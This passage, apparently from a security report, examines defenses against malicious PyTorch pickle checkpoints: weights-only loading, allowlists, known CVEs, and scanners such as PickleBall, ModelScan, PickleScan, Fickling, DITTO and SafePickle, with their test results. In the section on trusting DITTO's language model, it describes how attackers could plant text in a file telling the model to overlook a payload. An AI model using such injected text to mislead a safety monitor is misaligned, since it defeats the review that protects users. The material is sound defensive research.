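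Finally, the function rejects TorchScript archives and files in the older format. According to PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, it also stops with an error at any opcode outside a fixed set. That set doesn't include `STACK_GLOBAL`, so the function can't read many pickles in newer formats. A file it can't read has not passed the check, so the auditor has to go back to the disassembly.

### A warning about a harmless model

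Kellas and colleagues describe a case that needed all of this. The model `flair/ner-english-fast` finds names in English text, such as those of people and places, and users have downloaded it more than a million times. It is a pickle file made with flair, a Python library for text processing. Its Hugging Face page showed a warning that some of the file's imports were suspicious and needed attention.

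The restricted mode of `torch.load` could not answer the question. Flair's models use globals that this mode doesn't permit, so flair's own loading function, `SequenceTagger.load`, turns it off. Anyone who followed the model's instructions would have run the whole pickle and had only the warning to judge it by.

The researchers first read the operations in the file to see what it did with the imports. They then read flair's source code to check that a flair model would normally perform those operations, and concluded that the model was harmless. They needed the source code to learn whether a text-processing model has any use for the objects the file created, but they could not have learned from it whether somebody had added an extra call to this particular file.

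Kellas and colleagues point out that it would be a lot of work for every user to do this for every model. A company can at least avoid repeating the work by recording the file's SHA-256 hash, the globals it references and the version of flair that the auditor read. A coworker who later downloads the file only has to compare the hash and the version. If the hash has changed, someone has replaced the file and the auditor has to read the new one. If only flair has changed, the auditor can limit the review to the classes and functions that the file references.

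## Loaders that restrict what a checkpoint can call

Few users have time to read a checkpoint's opcodes and look up its globals in a library's source code. A restricted loader can save them most of this work by limiting what any file can call. PyTorch's restricted mode, weights-only loading, permits only the items on an allowlist.

### How weights-only loading reads a pickle

With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load` replaces Python's pickle machine with its own interpreter, a file of about 550 lines. In PyTorch 2.6, this interpreter accepts 34 opcodes, roughly half of those in the pickle format, and raises an error on any other. `GLOBAL` is the only one of them that fetches a function or class by name.

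Python's pickle machine imports whatever module `GLOBAL` names. PyTorch's interpreter instead joins the module and the name into one string, such as `collections.OrderedDict`, and looks it up in a table of functions and classes already in memory, without importing anything. If the string isn't in the table, loading stops.

Most of the table is PyTorch's tensor classes, storage classes and number types, along with 13 functions that rebuild tensors. It includes only a few items from Python itself, such as `OrderedDict`, `set`, `complex` and `_codecs.encode`. It omits NumPy's functions because PyTorch's developers don't control them, according to a comment in the source code.

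The interpreter also limits what a file can do with the objects it fetches:

| Opcode | Python's pickle machine | Weights-only loading in PyTorch 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` | Imports any function or class | Looks it up in the table |
| `REDUCE` | Calls any function or class on the stack | Calls only those in the table |
| `NEWOBJ` | Creates an object of any class | Accepts only classes in the table |
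| `BUILD` | Restores the state of any object | Accepts only objects whose class is in the table |
| `APPEND`, `APPENDS` | Adds items to any object that accepts them | Adds items only to lists |
| `SETITEM`, `SETITEMS` | Writes to any object that accepts keys and values | Does the same |

The check at `REDUCE` is needed as well as the one at `GLOBAL` because a permitted function could return another function, which the file could then try to call. The missing check in the last row was a mistake that PyTorch's developers corrected in version 2.10.

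This script saves a harmless file that calls `print`, then tries to load it:

```python
import torch

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("hello",)

torch.save(Greeting(), "greeting.pt")
torch.load("greeting.pt")
```

From version 2.6 on, the last line fails with an error message that includes "GLOBAL builtins.print was not an allowed global by default". It doesn't print "hello", because the interpreter stops at the import, before reaching `REDUCE`. With `weights_only=False`, the same line would print it.

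An error like this shows only that a name is missing from the table. The interpreter doesn't import any modules, even PyTorch's own, so a checkpoint from a training run on several GPUs may fail to load until the program imports `torch.distributed.tensor`. The cause is harmless, and the error message identifies the missing import.

### Where the restriction is on

PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in version 1.13, in 2022. The first version, described in *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, permitted little more than numbers, strings, lists, dictionaries and tensors. It was off by default, so it protected only people who knew about it. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and turned the mode on by default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default in November 2024, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki pointed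 to an attack at ByteDance, where an intern had reportedly put malicious code into checkpoints to disrupt large training runs.

The default doesn't apply everywhere. If a program passes its own `pickle_module` to `torch.load` and doesn't mention `weights_only`, PyTorch uses the unrestricted mode. Two environment variables can also change the mode from outside the program. This is how they affect ordinary calls in version 2.6 or later, according to PyTorch:

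| Call | Neither variable | `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` | `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.load(file)` | Restricted | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| `torch.load(file, weights_only=True)` | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| `torch.load(file, weights_only=False)` | Unrestricted | Restricted | Unrestricted |

An auditor who reads only the Python code could therefore think a plain `torch.load(file)` is restricted when a start-up script has turned the restriction off. The auditor should search start-up scripts and container settings for both variables, and write `weights_only=True` wherever possible, since the second variable has no effect on calls that include this argument.

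TorchFix lists `torch.load` calls that don't set `weights_only`, and Bandit's B614 rule flags unsafe uses of `torch.load`. Both should scan installed libraries as well as the company's own code, because a library can turn the restriction off without the user's knowledge.

### What a user takes on by allowing more

When the loader refuses a file, its error message suggests two ways to load it anyway. The user can set `weights_only=False`, which brings back Python's pickle machine and everything a malicious file can do with it, or add the missing function or class to the allowlist with `add_safe_globals`. The message says to do either only for a trusted source, but a hurried user may well copy the suggested line without reading that warning.

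Adding one name is much safer than turning the restriction off, but it may permit more than the user expects. If the name is a function, any checkpoint can call it with any arguments. In the example above, `add_safe_globals([print])` would let `greeting.pt` print its message. If the name is a class, a checkpoint can create objects of that class and set their state, which may run the class's constructor or its `__setstate__` method. `TextReader`, the example class from the Python documentation, reopens a file in `__setstate__`, so allowing it would let any checkpoint open any file the user can read.

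PyTorch 2.6 refuses everything from the modules `os`, `sys`, `posix` and `nt`, even if the user tries to allow it. The list includes `posix` and `nt` because Python keeps `os.system` in `posix` on Linux and in `nt` on Windows. It doesn't include `builtins`, so PyTorch won't stop a user from allowing `eval` or `exec`.

An addition also lasts longer than most users need. `add_safe_globals` affects every checkpoint that the program loads afterwards, including ones from strangers. A safer choice is `safe_globals`, which permits the names only inside a `with` block. Here it loads a training checkpoint that contains a test score saved as a NumPy number:

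```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from torch.serialization import safe_globals

allowed = [
    (np._core.multiarray.scalar, "numpy.core.multiarray.scalar"),
    np.dtype,
    np.dtypes.Float64DType,
]
with safe_globals(allowed):
    checkpoint = torch.load("training.pt")
```

The first item pairs a function with the name that the file uses for it. The pair is needed here because NumPy 2 renamed the module and the checkpoint still has the old name. In someone else's code, the auditor should check both the function and the name, since a harmless-looking name could stand for a different function. `torch.serialization.get_safe_globals()` lists everything that the program and its libraries have added so far.

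PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model, if the user trusts them. If the user isn't sure, it is better to load the checkpoint on a disposable machine, save only the model's state dict, and copy that to the normal machine. A payload in the old checkpoint could have tampered with the new file, so the user should still load the new file in restricted mode.

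### PyTorch's own warnings

PyTorch's developers have never presented weights-only loading as a complete defense. The security policy they published with version 2.6 said that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running a stranger's model is equivalent to running a stranger's code. It recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine. It called weights-only loading "secure to our knowledge" but said that the safetensors format had a much smaller attack surface.

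The policy also affects which bug reports the developers accept. They don't consider it a vulnerability in PyTorch if a malicious checkpoint runs code because the user set `weights_only=False`.

In October 2025 PyTorch added the mode's limitations to its security policy and documentation. One is denial of service. For example, a small file can use permitted functions to create objects so large that the computer runs out of memory. The other is memory corruption, in which a program writes to memory that belongs to something else. This can crash the program or, at worst, let an attacker run code. The developers say they try to prevent memory corruption but that it may still be possible.

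Memory corruption can also happen after loading. A sparse tensor, for example, saves space by storing only its nonzero values and their positions. If a file gives a position outside the tensor, later code may read or write in the wrong place. According to the *torch.load* documentation for PyTorch 2.14, restricted mode always checks the positions in sparse tensors it loads, although this can be slow for large checkpoints. The check doesn't help if the file stores positions and values as two ordinary tensors that the user's program later combines.

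The same page warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source." That is stricter than the version 2.6 policy, which warned only against loading untrusted checkpoints with the restriction off. Many people will ignore the warning because they routinely download models from strangers, but restricted mode makes that much less dangerous than it used to be.

### Two flaws in the restricted mode

In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) reported that a model file could run an attacker's commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with `weights_only=True`. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The attack worked because `torch.load` also accepted TorchScript archives, which contain program code, and passed them to a separate loader that did not use the allowlist. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has rejected TorchScript archives when `weights_only=True`.

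The researcher who found the flaw noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that people used `weights_only=True` because PyTorch's documentation called it safe. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had done the same to fix a vulnerability of their own, but Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357* explains that the fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch. An auditor who read vLLM's source would have seen the safer setting on every call, but whether it worked also depended on the installed version of PyTorch.

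The second flaw, CVE-2026-24747, is the checkpoint vulnerability of January 2026 that could corrupt memory. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), Ji'an Zhou found that PyTorch didn't check whether `SETITEM` was writing to a dictionary, or whether the archive held as many numbers as a storage declared. PyTorch fixed both problems in version 2.10. A manual inspection that compared each storage's declared length with the size of its archive entry would have revealed the false length.

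A tool that checks for vulnerable packages could miss this flaw, because one OSV record names the package `pytorch` and users install it from PyPI as `torch`. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) covers the same flaw under the right name. Linux distributions need a separate check. They sometimes add a security fix without moving to a new version, so their own lists are more reliable than the version number. In mid-2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, one based on version 1.13.1 and the other on 2.6.0.

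Some loading flaws in PyTorch are unrelated to this mode. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes one in version 2.10 that affects the loader for `.pt2` files, a different model format. Exploiting it requires local access to the machine, and a working exploit is public. The developers had not yet responded to the report when OSV recorded it in March 2026.

An allowlist can't prevent flaws like CVE-2026-24747 because it controls which functions a file can call, but not whether those functions handle bad input correctly. For example, nearly every checkpoint needs `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, which takes the tensor's size and stride from the file. In `tensor.pt`, the earlier example, a stride of (3, 1) put the last of the six numbers at position 5. A stride of (300, 1) would put it at position 302, far outside the storage. PyTorch's compiled code has to detect this and every other invalid combination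 an attacker might try. If one check is missing, a file can cause damage using only permitted functions.

Code that runs after loading can contain such errors too. GitLab lists memory errors in ordinary PyTorch functions, including `torch.lstm_cell`, which is part of a common type of layer. According to the advisory for that function, an attack requires local access, but a program may well pass values from a downloaded checkpoint to functions like it.

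### Models that the loader refuses

The restriction also causes problems for honest users. Kellas and colleagues sampled popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had a model that weights-only loading blocks. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

Kellas and colleagues also tried to load 252 benign models made with 16 libraries. Weights-only loading refused all 95 models from four of the libraries (flair, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of YOLO) and none from the other 12. Models from the four used 18 to 63 different globals per library, compared with three to five for the others. A company that works with text embeddings may therefore never see a refusal, while one that uses YOLO to detect objects will see one for almost every model.

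Users press the developers of affected libraries to make old models load, so some developers, including flair's, turn the restriction off. The `weights_only=False` in flair's source code is therefore an ordinary compatibility measure, but it leaves users unprotected against a malicious flair model. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 would override this setting, but flair's models would then stop loading.

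The loader also refused all 84 malicious files in the same test. A quarter of the test files were malicious, yet more than half of the loader's 179 refusals were of harmless models. Malicious models are much rarer in normal use, so nearly all refusals there will be of harmless models, and users may get into the habit of overriding them.

### A separate allowlist for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce these refusals. It replaces PyTorch's single allowlist with one for each type of model. It derives each list from the source code of the library that made the model. The idea is that a harmless file needs only the classes and functions that rebuild the model and its parts. `os.system` has no role in rebuilding a text classifier, so it should never appear on the classifier's list.

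For each type of model, PickleBall produces a list of allowed imports and a shorter list of allowed calls. It does this without seeing the model file:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and checks whether the class has a `__reduce__` method.
3. If so, it adds the function that `__reduce__` returns to both lists, and adds the types of that function's arguments, and of any saved state, to the queue.
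4. If not, it adds the class to the allowed imports only. It then adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

Here is how this works for the paper's made-up library, in which a `Model` has an attribute called `weights` of type `Tensor`:

| Class from the queue | Has `__reduce__`? | Added to allowed imports | Added to allowed calls | Added to the queue |
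|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No | `Model` | Nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | Yes | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | Nothing, because the argument is a plain string |

A file can now only create a `Model` and call `read_weights_to_tensor`. It can't call `Model` as a function; PickleBall creates the object through the class's `__new__` method, which doesn't run the constructor.

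When a program loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and applies the lists. It also prevents a file from changing an object's `__name__` or `__module__`, because an attacker could otherwise rename a forbidden function to match a permitted one.

If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall replaces it with a stub, an empty stand-in that records the name and raises a security error if anything calls it or reads from it. Models can therefore still load when they contain leftovers from training that aren't needed to use the model, such as an optimizer's settings. The stub also protects against an attacker who replaces one of the model's methods with a forbidden function, because the program gets an error when it calls that method.

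The test used the same 252 benign models and 84 malicious files. Of the malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to evade scanners. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same result on a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only loading | Loaded by PickleBall |
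|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files. Unpickling a model took an average of 2.62% longer than with the version of pickle written in Python, which is slower than the C version that programs normally use. Working out the lists took up to 30 seconds per library, and a developer has to repeat it only when the library changes.

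Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 occurred because a YOLO model's file and the library used different names for the same class, such as `models.common.Conv` and `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. A table of equivalent names might fix many of these. Two MeloTTS models loaded normally but failed later, when the library loaded a second pickle file while producing speech and that file called something that wasn't on the list.

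Stubs could in theory leave a model slightly broken in ways a single test input wouldn't show. Kellas and colleagues therefore ran the loaded models from flair, PyAnnote and YOLO on larger datasets of text, speech and photos. The results matched those of models loaded with ordinary pickle, and no stub raised an error.

PickleBall isn't fully automatic yet. Python code often doesn't declare an attribute's type, so the analysis relies on guesses, and it can miss attributes that a program adds later. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyze them, changing up to about 100 lines in each. They also reused the weights-only allowlist for PyTorch's own layers, because much of PyTorch is written in C++, which PickleBall can't analyze.

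PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but they were an easy test. They relied on functions such as `eval` and `system`, which no model needs, so any reasonable allowlist would have stopped them, as weights-only loading did. None was designed to attack PickleBall using only the functions it permits.

PickleBall would let such an attacker use many functions that the models didn't use. It allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports per library, although the models used no more than 63. It allowed calls to between 61 and 64 functions, and the models used at most 11. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might do harm by combining permitted functions or giving them unusual arguments. They know of no such attack and leave the question to future research. Even the made-up library has this weakness, because an attacker can choose the file name passed to `read_weights_to_tensor`. An auditor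 who uses PickleBall should therefore start with the list of about 60 allowed functions and check which can open files, connect to a network or load more code.

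## Scanners and the problem of false alarms

A restricted loader enforces its rules while it loads a file, so a harmless model that breaks them will not load. A scanner inspects the file beforehand, reports anything suspicious, and lets the user decide whether to load it. People can therefore keep using models like flair's and YOLO's, provided they can tell which warnings matter.

### Three scanners and their lists

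ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, so a global that isn't on the list raises no alarm. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the scanner reads a model file as data, without loading it, and searches for patterns of unsafe code. It ranks each match as critical, high, medium or low.

PickleScan has both a denylist and an allowlist. It flags the globals on its denylist, and also those that are on neither list. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* shows its report on a demonstration file:

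```
global import '__builtin__ eval' FOUND
```

The line identifies the global but not the code that the file passes to `eval`. An auditor still has to disassemble the file to find out what it does.

Fickling applies several checks to its Python translation of the pickle, including an allowlist. Trail of Bits' *Fickling* gives the tool's report on a file that calls `eval`. The report flags the call as almost certain evidence of a malicious file and also shows that the file never uses the result. An unused result is a useful clue for auditors too, because an ordinary pickle calls functions to build parts of a model and so normally uses what they return.

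Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded pickle files, lists each file's imports on its website, and highlights the suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes this as "not 100% foolproof" and says that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. Hugging Face also runs ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, which does not cover pickle attacks.

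A denylist can't be complete, because it would have to include the dangerous functions of practically every Python library. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on their 336 test files, it raised no false alarms but missed 9 of the 84 files they had labelled malicious. Five of the nine used functions that weren't on its denylist, three loaded their payload from somewhere else, and one had its payload in a part of the file that ModelScan did not read. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) describes a malicious test file that the company uploaded to Hugging Face without any scanner flagging it.

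A scanner that monitors a file as it loads has the same weakness if it checks for too few actions. Kellas and colleagues also tested ModelTracer, a research tool that loads a model and raises an alarm if the model makes any of four system calls, such as those that start a program or open a connection. It missed 40 of the 84 files, partly because it ignored dangerous file reads and writes. It is also unsafe to run on a normal machine because it has to load a possibly malicious file.

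### Why the name of a global is not enough

A longer denylist catches more attacks, but it also flags more harmless models. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers disassembled all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious, but ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling flagged all 21.

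Most of those 21 files were fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr` to fetch an attribute of an object. This harmless script uses it in two ways:

```python
import builtins, torch

layer = torch.nn.Linear(2, 1)
getattr(layer, "forward")
getattr(builtins, "print")("hello")
```

The third line of code fetches the method that computes a layer's output. The last line fetches `print` from Python's built-in functions and calls it, and an attacker could fetch a much more dangerous function the same way. A scanner that reports only the name `getattr` would report both lines identically.

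The usage context separates them. It consists of what the file passes to the function, which object the function acts on, and what the file does with the result. Qin and colleagues give four examples of harmless models that all three scanners flagged:

| Model | Flagged global | What the file does with it |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | `getattr` | Fetches the `forward` method of a Detect module |
| CUNI_FT-CROSS-LoRA | `getattr` | Looks up fixed settings, such as `SchedulerType.LINEAR` |
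| AIFS, a weather model | `functools.partial` | Stores instructions for creating standard layers |
| BoltzGen | `dim_zero_sum`, from the torchmetrics library | Records which function a performance measure uses to add up results |

`functools.partial` makes a new function from an existing one by filling in some of its arguments. For example, `partial(int, base=2)` makes a function that converts binary strings to integers, so it turns "101" into 5. A weather model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses `partial` to prepare functions that create layers with particular settings, which is a sensible way to describe a neural network. A scanner has some reason to flag `partial`, because an attacker could use it to prepare a shell command. The auditor has to check which function the file passes to it.

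Some commercial scanners already examine context. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code in a model's weights "is not always malicious", so a scanner from the security company JFrog analyzes how the file uses it. For `getattr`, JFrog recommends checking which attribute the code fetches, from which object, and whether anyone untrusted controls either. An auditor can check the same things manually. A file that fetches `forward` from one of its own layers usually needs no further investigation, but if it fetches a function from a module that deals with files or processes, the auditor should find out why a model would need it.

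### How DITTO examines the context

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, automates this kind of review in four steps:

1. It passes the file to the framework's own loading function, such as `torch.load`, which opens any archive and finds the pickle as usual. DITTO takes over just before Python's pickle machine would start.
2. It simulates the pickle. DITTO carries out routine opcodes, such as those that create numbers and lists. If the file imports, calls or alters something that isn't on PyTorch's weights-only allowlist, DITTO creates a placeholder and records the operation and its inputs. Later operations on a placeholder produce further placeholders, so none of the suspicious calls takes place.
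3. It discards most of the record. Starting from the suspicious operations, DITTO works backwards to find everything they depended on, and removes the rest.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model. The instructions say that a benign model should only call functions to load its structure and weights. The language model describes how the file uses each suspicious global, then rates the whole file "likely benign" or "likely malicious" and explains why.

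For `print.pkl`, the earlier example file, the record would show the file importing `print`, then calling it with `{'hello': 0}`. For a YOLO model, it would show the file importing `getattr` and using it to fetch `forward` from a Detect module.

The third step matters because records can be very long. For one malicious model on Hugging Face, DITTO recorded 258 steps and kept two, which showed the file importing `eval` and calling it on a string of code. Across the test files, the third step cut the average input to the language model from about 255,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to 28,000. Without it, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and the analysis failed for eight files.

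DITTO examines only globals that aren't on PyTorch's allowlist, and it doesn't automatically raise an alarm for them. If someone found a way to do harm using only listed globals, DITTO would probably miss it. Qin and colleagues know of no such attack.

### The test on 1,051 files

Qin and colleagues tested the scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. Of the malicious files, 83 came from Kellas and colleagues' collection and nine were harmless demonstrations that Qin's team made. The team ran DITTO three times and averaged the results, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

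| Scanner | Files scanned | Seconds per file | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 0.162 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 0.206 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 0.247 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 4.211 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

F1 combines missed files and false alarms in one number. It equals 2T / (2T + F + M), where T is the number of malicious files the scanner flagged, F is the number of false alarms, and M is the number of malicious files it missed. A perfect scanner scores 1.

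The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to read. The published figures imply these counts for the whole collection:

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged | Passed | Not scanned | Benign files flagged | Passed | Not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 76 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 713 | 209 |
| PickleScan | 84 | 0 | 8 | 272 | 677 | 10 |
| Fickling | 82 | 1 | 9 | 951 | 5 | 3 |
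| DITTO | 92 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 952 | 0 |

PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0% excludes eight malicious files that it couldn't read. A company that loaded every file that didn't raise an alarm would load those eight if it used PickleScan, or 16 of the 92 malicious files if it used ModelScan. If the company treated unread files as suspicious instead, ModelScan would hold back 246 benign files, or 26%, and lose much of its advantage over PickleScan.

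These gaps arise because most scanners use their own code to find the pickle inside a model file, and that code may not handle every format the framework accepts. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that scanners missed attacks through 19 of 22 loading paths, the steps a framework takes to find and read the instructions in a model file.

An automated system should therefore accept a file only after a completed scan. ModelScan and PickleScan both return exit code 0 if the scan found nothing, 1 if it found something and 2 if it failed. ModelScan also returns 3 if it was given no file of a supported type, and its `--show-skipped` option lists the files it skipped. A script that blocks only code 1 would let through every file that the scanner could not read.

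DITTO avoids most of these gaps by using the framework's own loader, but it has to choose the right one. By default it goes by the file's extension, which can be misleading, so users can name the loading function themselves and should name the one their own program will call. Running DITTO on a disposable machine is also sensible, because an untrusted file could exploit a bug in the loader before DITTO takes over.

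### How far to trust the language model

DITTO raised 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven cases, the language model's output contradicted itself. For one NVIDIA model, the output described the file's operations as standard and identified nothing malicious, but rated the file "likely malicious". In the other 13 cases, the record contained too little information to show that an operation was harmless. One file, for instance, rebuilt a NumPy array from an unusual, incomplete description.

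DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO raised only three false alarms but missed 24 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

The 24 missed files were demonstrations that, for example, ran a shell command to print a message. GPT-4.1-nano's assessment that these files would do no damage was arguably correct. An auditor would still want to know about the command, because loading a model gives no reason to run one and an attacker could replace the message with something harmful. A company that changes the language model should repeat the test before relying on the new one.

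DITTO's perfect detection rate also rests on only 92 files. If its true false-negative rate were 3.2%, it would still have a 5% chance of catching all 92. The real rate could be higher if attackers write files to evade DITTO, for instance by including text that tells the language model to ignore a dangerous operation. Qin and colleagues tried this once, placing a payload and a misleading instruction among more than 800 other suspicious steps. DITTO still flagged the file, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. The auditor can check the verdict against the recorded steps, which don't depend on the language model.

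Sending the recorded steps to a language model on someone else's server may also reveal details of a confidential model. DITTO sends only the steps it keeps, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The labels in such tests can be wrong. Kellas and colleagues had counted `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin` as malicious, but Qin and colleagues inspected it by hand, ran it in a sandbox, found it harmless and moved it to the benign group. PickleBall and weights-only loading had both blocked this file, so each had stopped 83 malicious files and refused one more harmless model than the original results showed.

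### Why Fickling has two very different results

Two tests of Fickling used different allowlists and had very different results. The false-positive rate was 99.5% in one, while in Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99% of the safe ones.

Qin and colleagues say Fickling's default list permits only a few built-in globals, such as `set` and `bool`. Nearly every PyTorch checkpoint needs `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, so Fickling will flag almost all of them when it uses that list. The list might suit a program that exchanges simple Python objects, but it is little use for choosing between models.

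Trail of Bits tested a separate allowlist for machine learning. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them used the same few imports. It reviewed these by hand and permitted the harmless ones. To qualify, an import must not:

- run code or lead to code running
- read or change an object's attributes or items
- import other Python objects or give access to ones already in memory
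- start another round of deserialization

The second rule excludes `getattr` regardless of how the file uses it. Trail of Bits was willing to reject some harmless models to avoid analyzing context.

A user turns on this allowlist with two lines at the start of a program:

```python
import fickling
fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()
```

Fickling then checks every import while a pickle loads and stops at the first one that isn't on the list. Used this way, it works more like a restricted loader than a scanner. Users can allow more imports with the `also_allow` argument, which carries the same risk as adding names to PyTorch's allowlist.

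Trail of Bits' test was also easier in some ways. The company made its malicious files by inserting payloads into ordinary ones, which added an import that an allowlist would easily catch. It does not report whether the safe test files overlapped with the 3,000 it used to write the list. If they did, the 1% false-positive rate would underestimate the rate for new models.

The general check also had a serious bug. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) explains that in versions up to 0.1.11, one part of the check stopped the comparison with the machine-learning allowlist from running. Fickling could therefore rate a malicious file "likely safe", and `fickling.load()` would then load it. Trail of Bits fixed this in version 0.1.12. The bug suppressed alarms, so it can't explain the 99.5%.

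### Classifying files by their opcodes

In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) tried a scanner that ignores the names of globals. It counts how often each opcode appears in a file and divides by the total number of opcodes. A classifier learns which proportions are typical of malicious files. They trained and tested the classifier on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious.

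SafePickle can't distinguish between files that have the same proportions of opcodes. The earlier examples `dict.pkl` and `print.pkl` use the same nine opcodes once each, so every proportion is 1/9 in both files. SafePickle would have to classify them the same way, although one builds a dictionary and the other calls `print`. The method works only to the extent that malicious files tend to have a different mixture of opcodes from harmless ones, and it can't show an auditor which operation is suspicious.

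On files from SafePickle's own collection, its best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious ones and passed 96.9% of the benign ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 90.01%, compared with 7.23% to 62.75% for existing scanners, but these scores don't seem comparable. The detection rates fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 benign files. For a test of that size, 90.01% matches the average of two F1 scores, one for finding malicious files and one for recognizing benign ones. The formula used for the other scanners would give SafePickle about 82%, which would still put it ahead on this collection, but by less.

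SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. Trained on its own collection, the classifier caught 93% of the malicious files from Kellas and colleagues but passed only 60.8% of the benign ones. Even by the published F1 scores, PickleScan did better, with 86.79% against SafePickle's 81.22%. The usual F1 formula would give SafePickle about 59%, which is also below PickleBall's 76.09%.

SafePickle's strongest result was on nine files that Liu and colleagues had designed to defeat scanners. Ohayon and colleagues recreated the files, and SafePickle read and flagged all nine. It could be a useful addition to a scanner that fails on unusual archives, but its false alarms make it a poor choice by itself.

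### The same scanner in different tests

The tests disagree widely about how often a scanner flags harmless files:

| Test | Benign files | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 252 | 0% | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Ohayon and colleagues, on Kellas and colleagues' collection | 255 | 100% | 7.5% | 42.9% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, on their own collection | 648 | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |
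| Qin and colleagues | 959 | 4.9% | 28.7% | 99.5% |

The first two rows are the strangest, because ModelScan flagged none of the files in one and all of them in the other, though the two sets should be almost the same. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged whenever ModelScan's "Total Issues" field was above zero. Kellas and colleagues may have read the output differently or used another version. The mix of models also matters, since a collection with many YOLO files will produce more alarms than one with plain state dicts.

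A published rate is therefore a weak guide to what a particular company will see. The company can get a better estimate if it runs the scanner, with the settings it intends to use, on a few hundred models its staff have already reviewed. If the scanner flags 60 of 300, the company can expect to investigate roughly one new model in five.

### When malicious files are rare

Suppose a company scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. At the rates from Qin and colleagues' test, and assuming that each scanner can read every file, the results would be:

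| Scanner | Malicious files flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 92 | About 4,900 | 1.8% |
| PickleScan | 100 | About 28,700 | 0.3% |
| Fickling, with its default list | 99 | About 99,400 | 0.1% |
| DITTO | 100 | About 700 | 12.5% |

At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 300 eight-hour days to investigate PickleScan's alarms and a little over eight days to investigate DITTO's. Only about one in every 288 PickleScan alarms would lead to a malicious file, and staff working through them would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

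Before the scan, the odds that a file is malicious are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the share of malicious files the scanner flags, divided by its false-positive rate. For PickleScan this is 1 / 0.287, or about 3.5, so a flagged file is still almost certainly harmless. For DITTO it is 1 / 0.007, or about 143, which raises the odds to roughly 1 to 7. A scanner that caught every malicious file would need a false-positive rate of 0.1% for half its alarms to be real.

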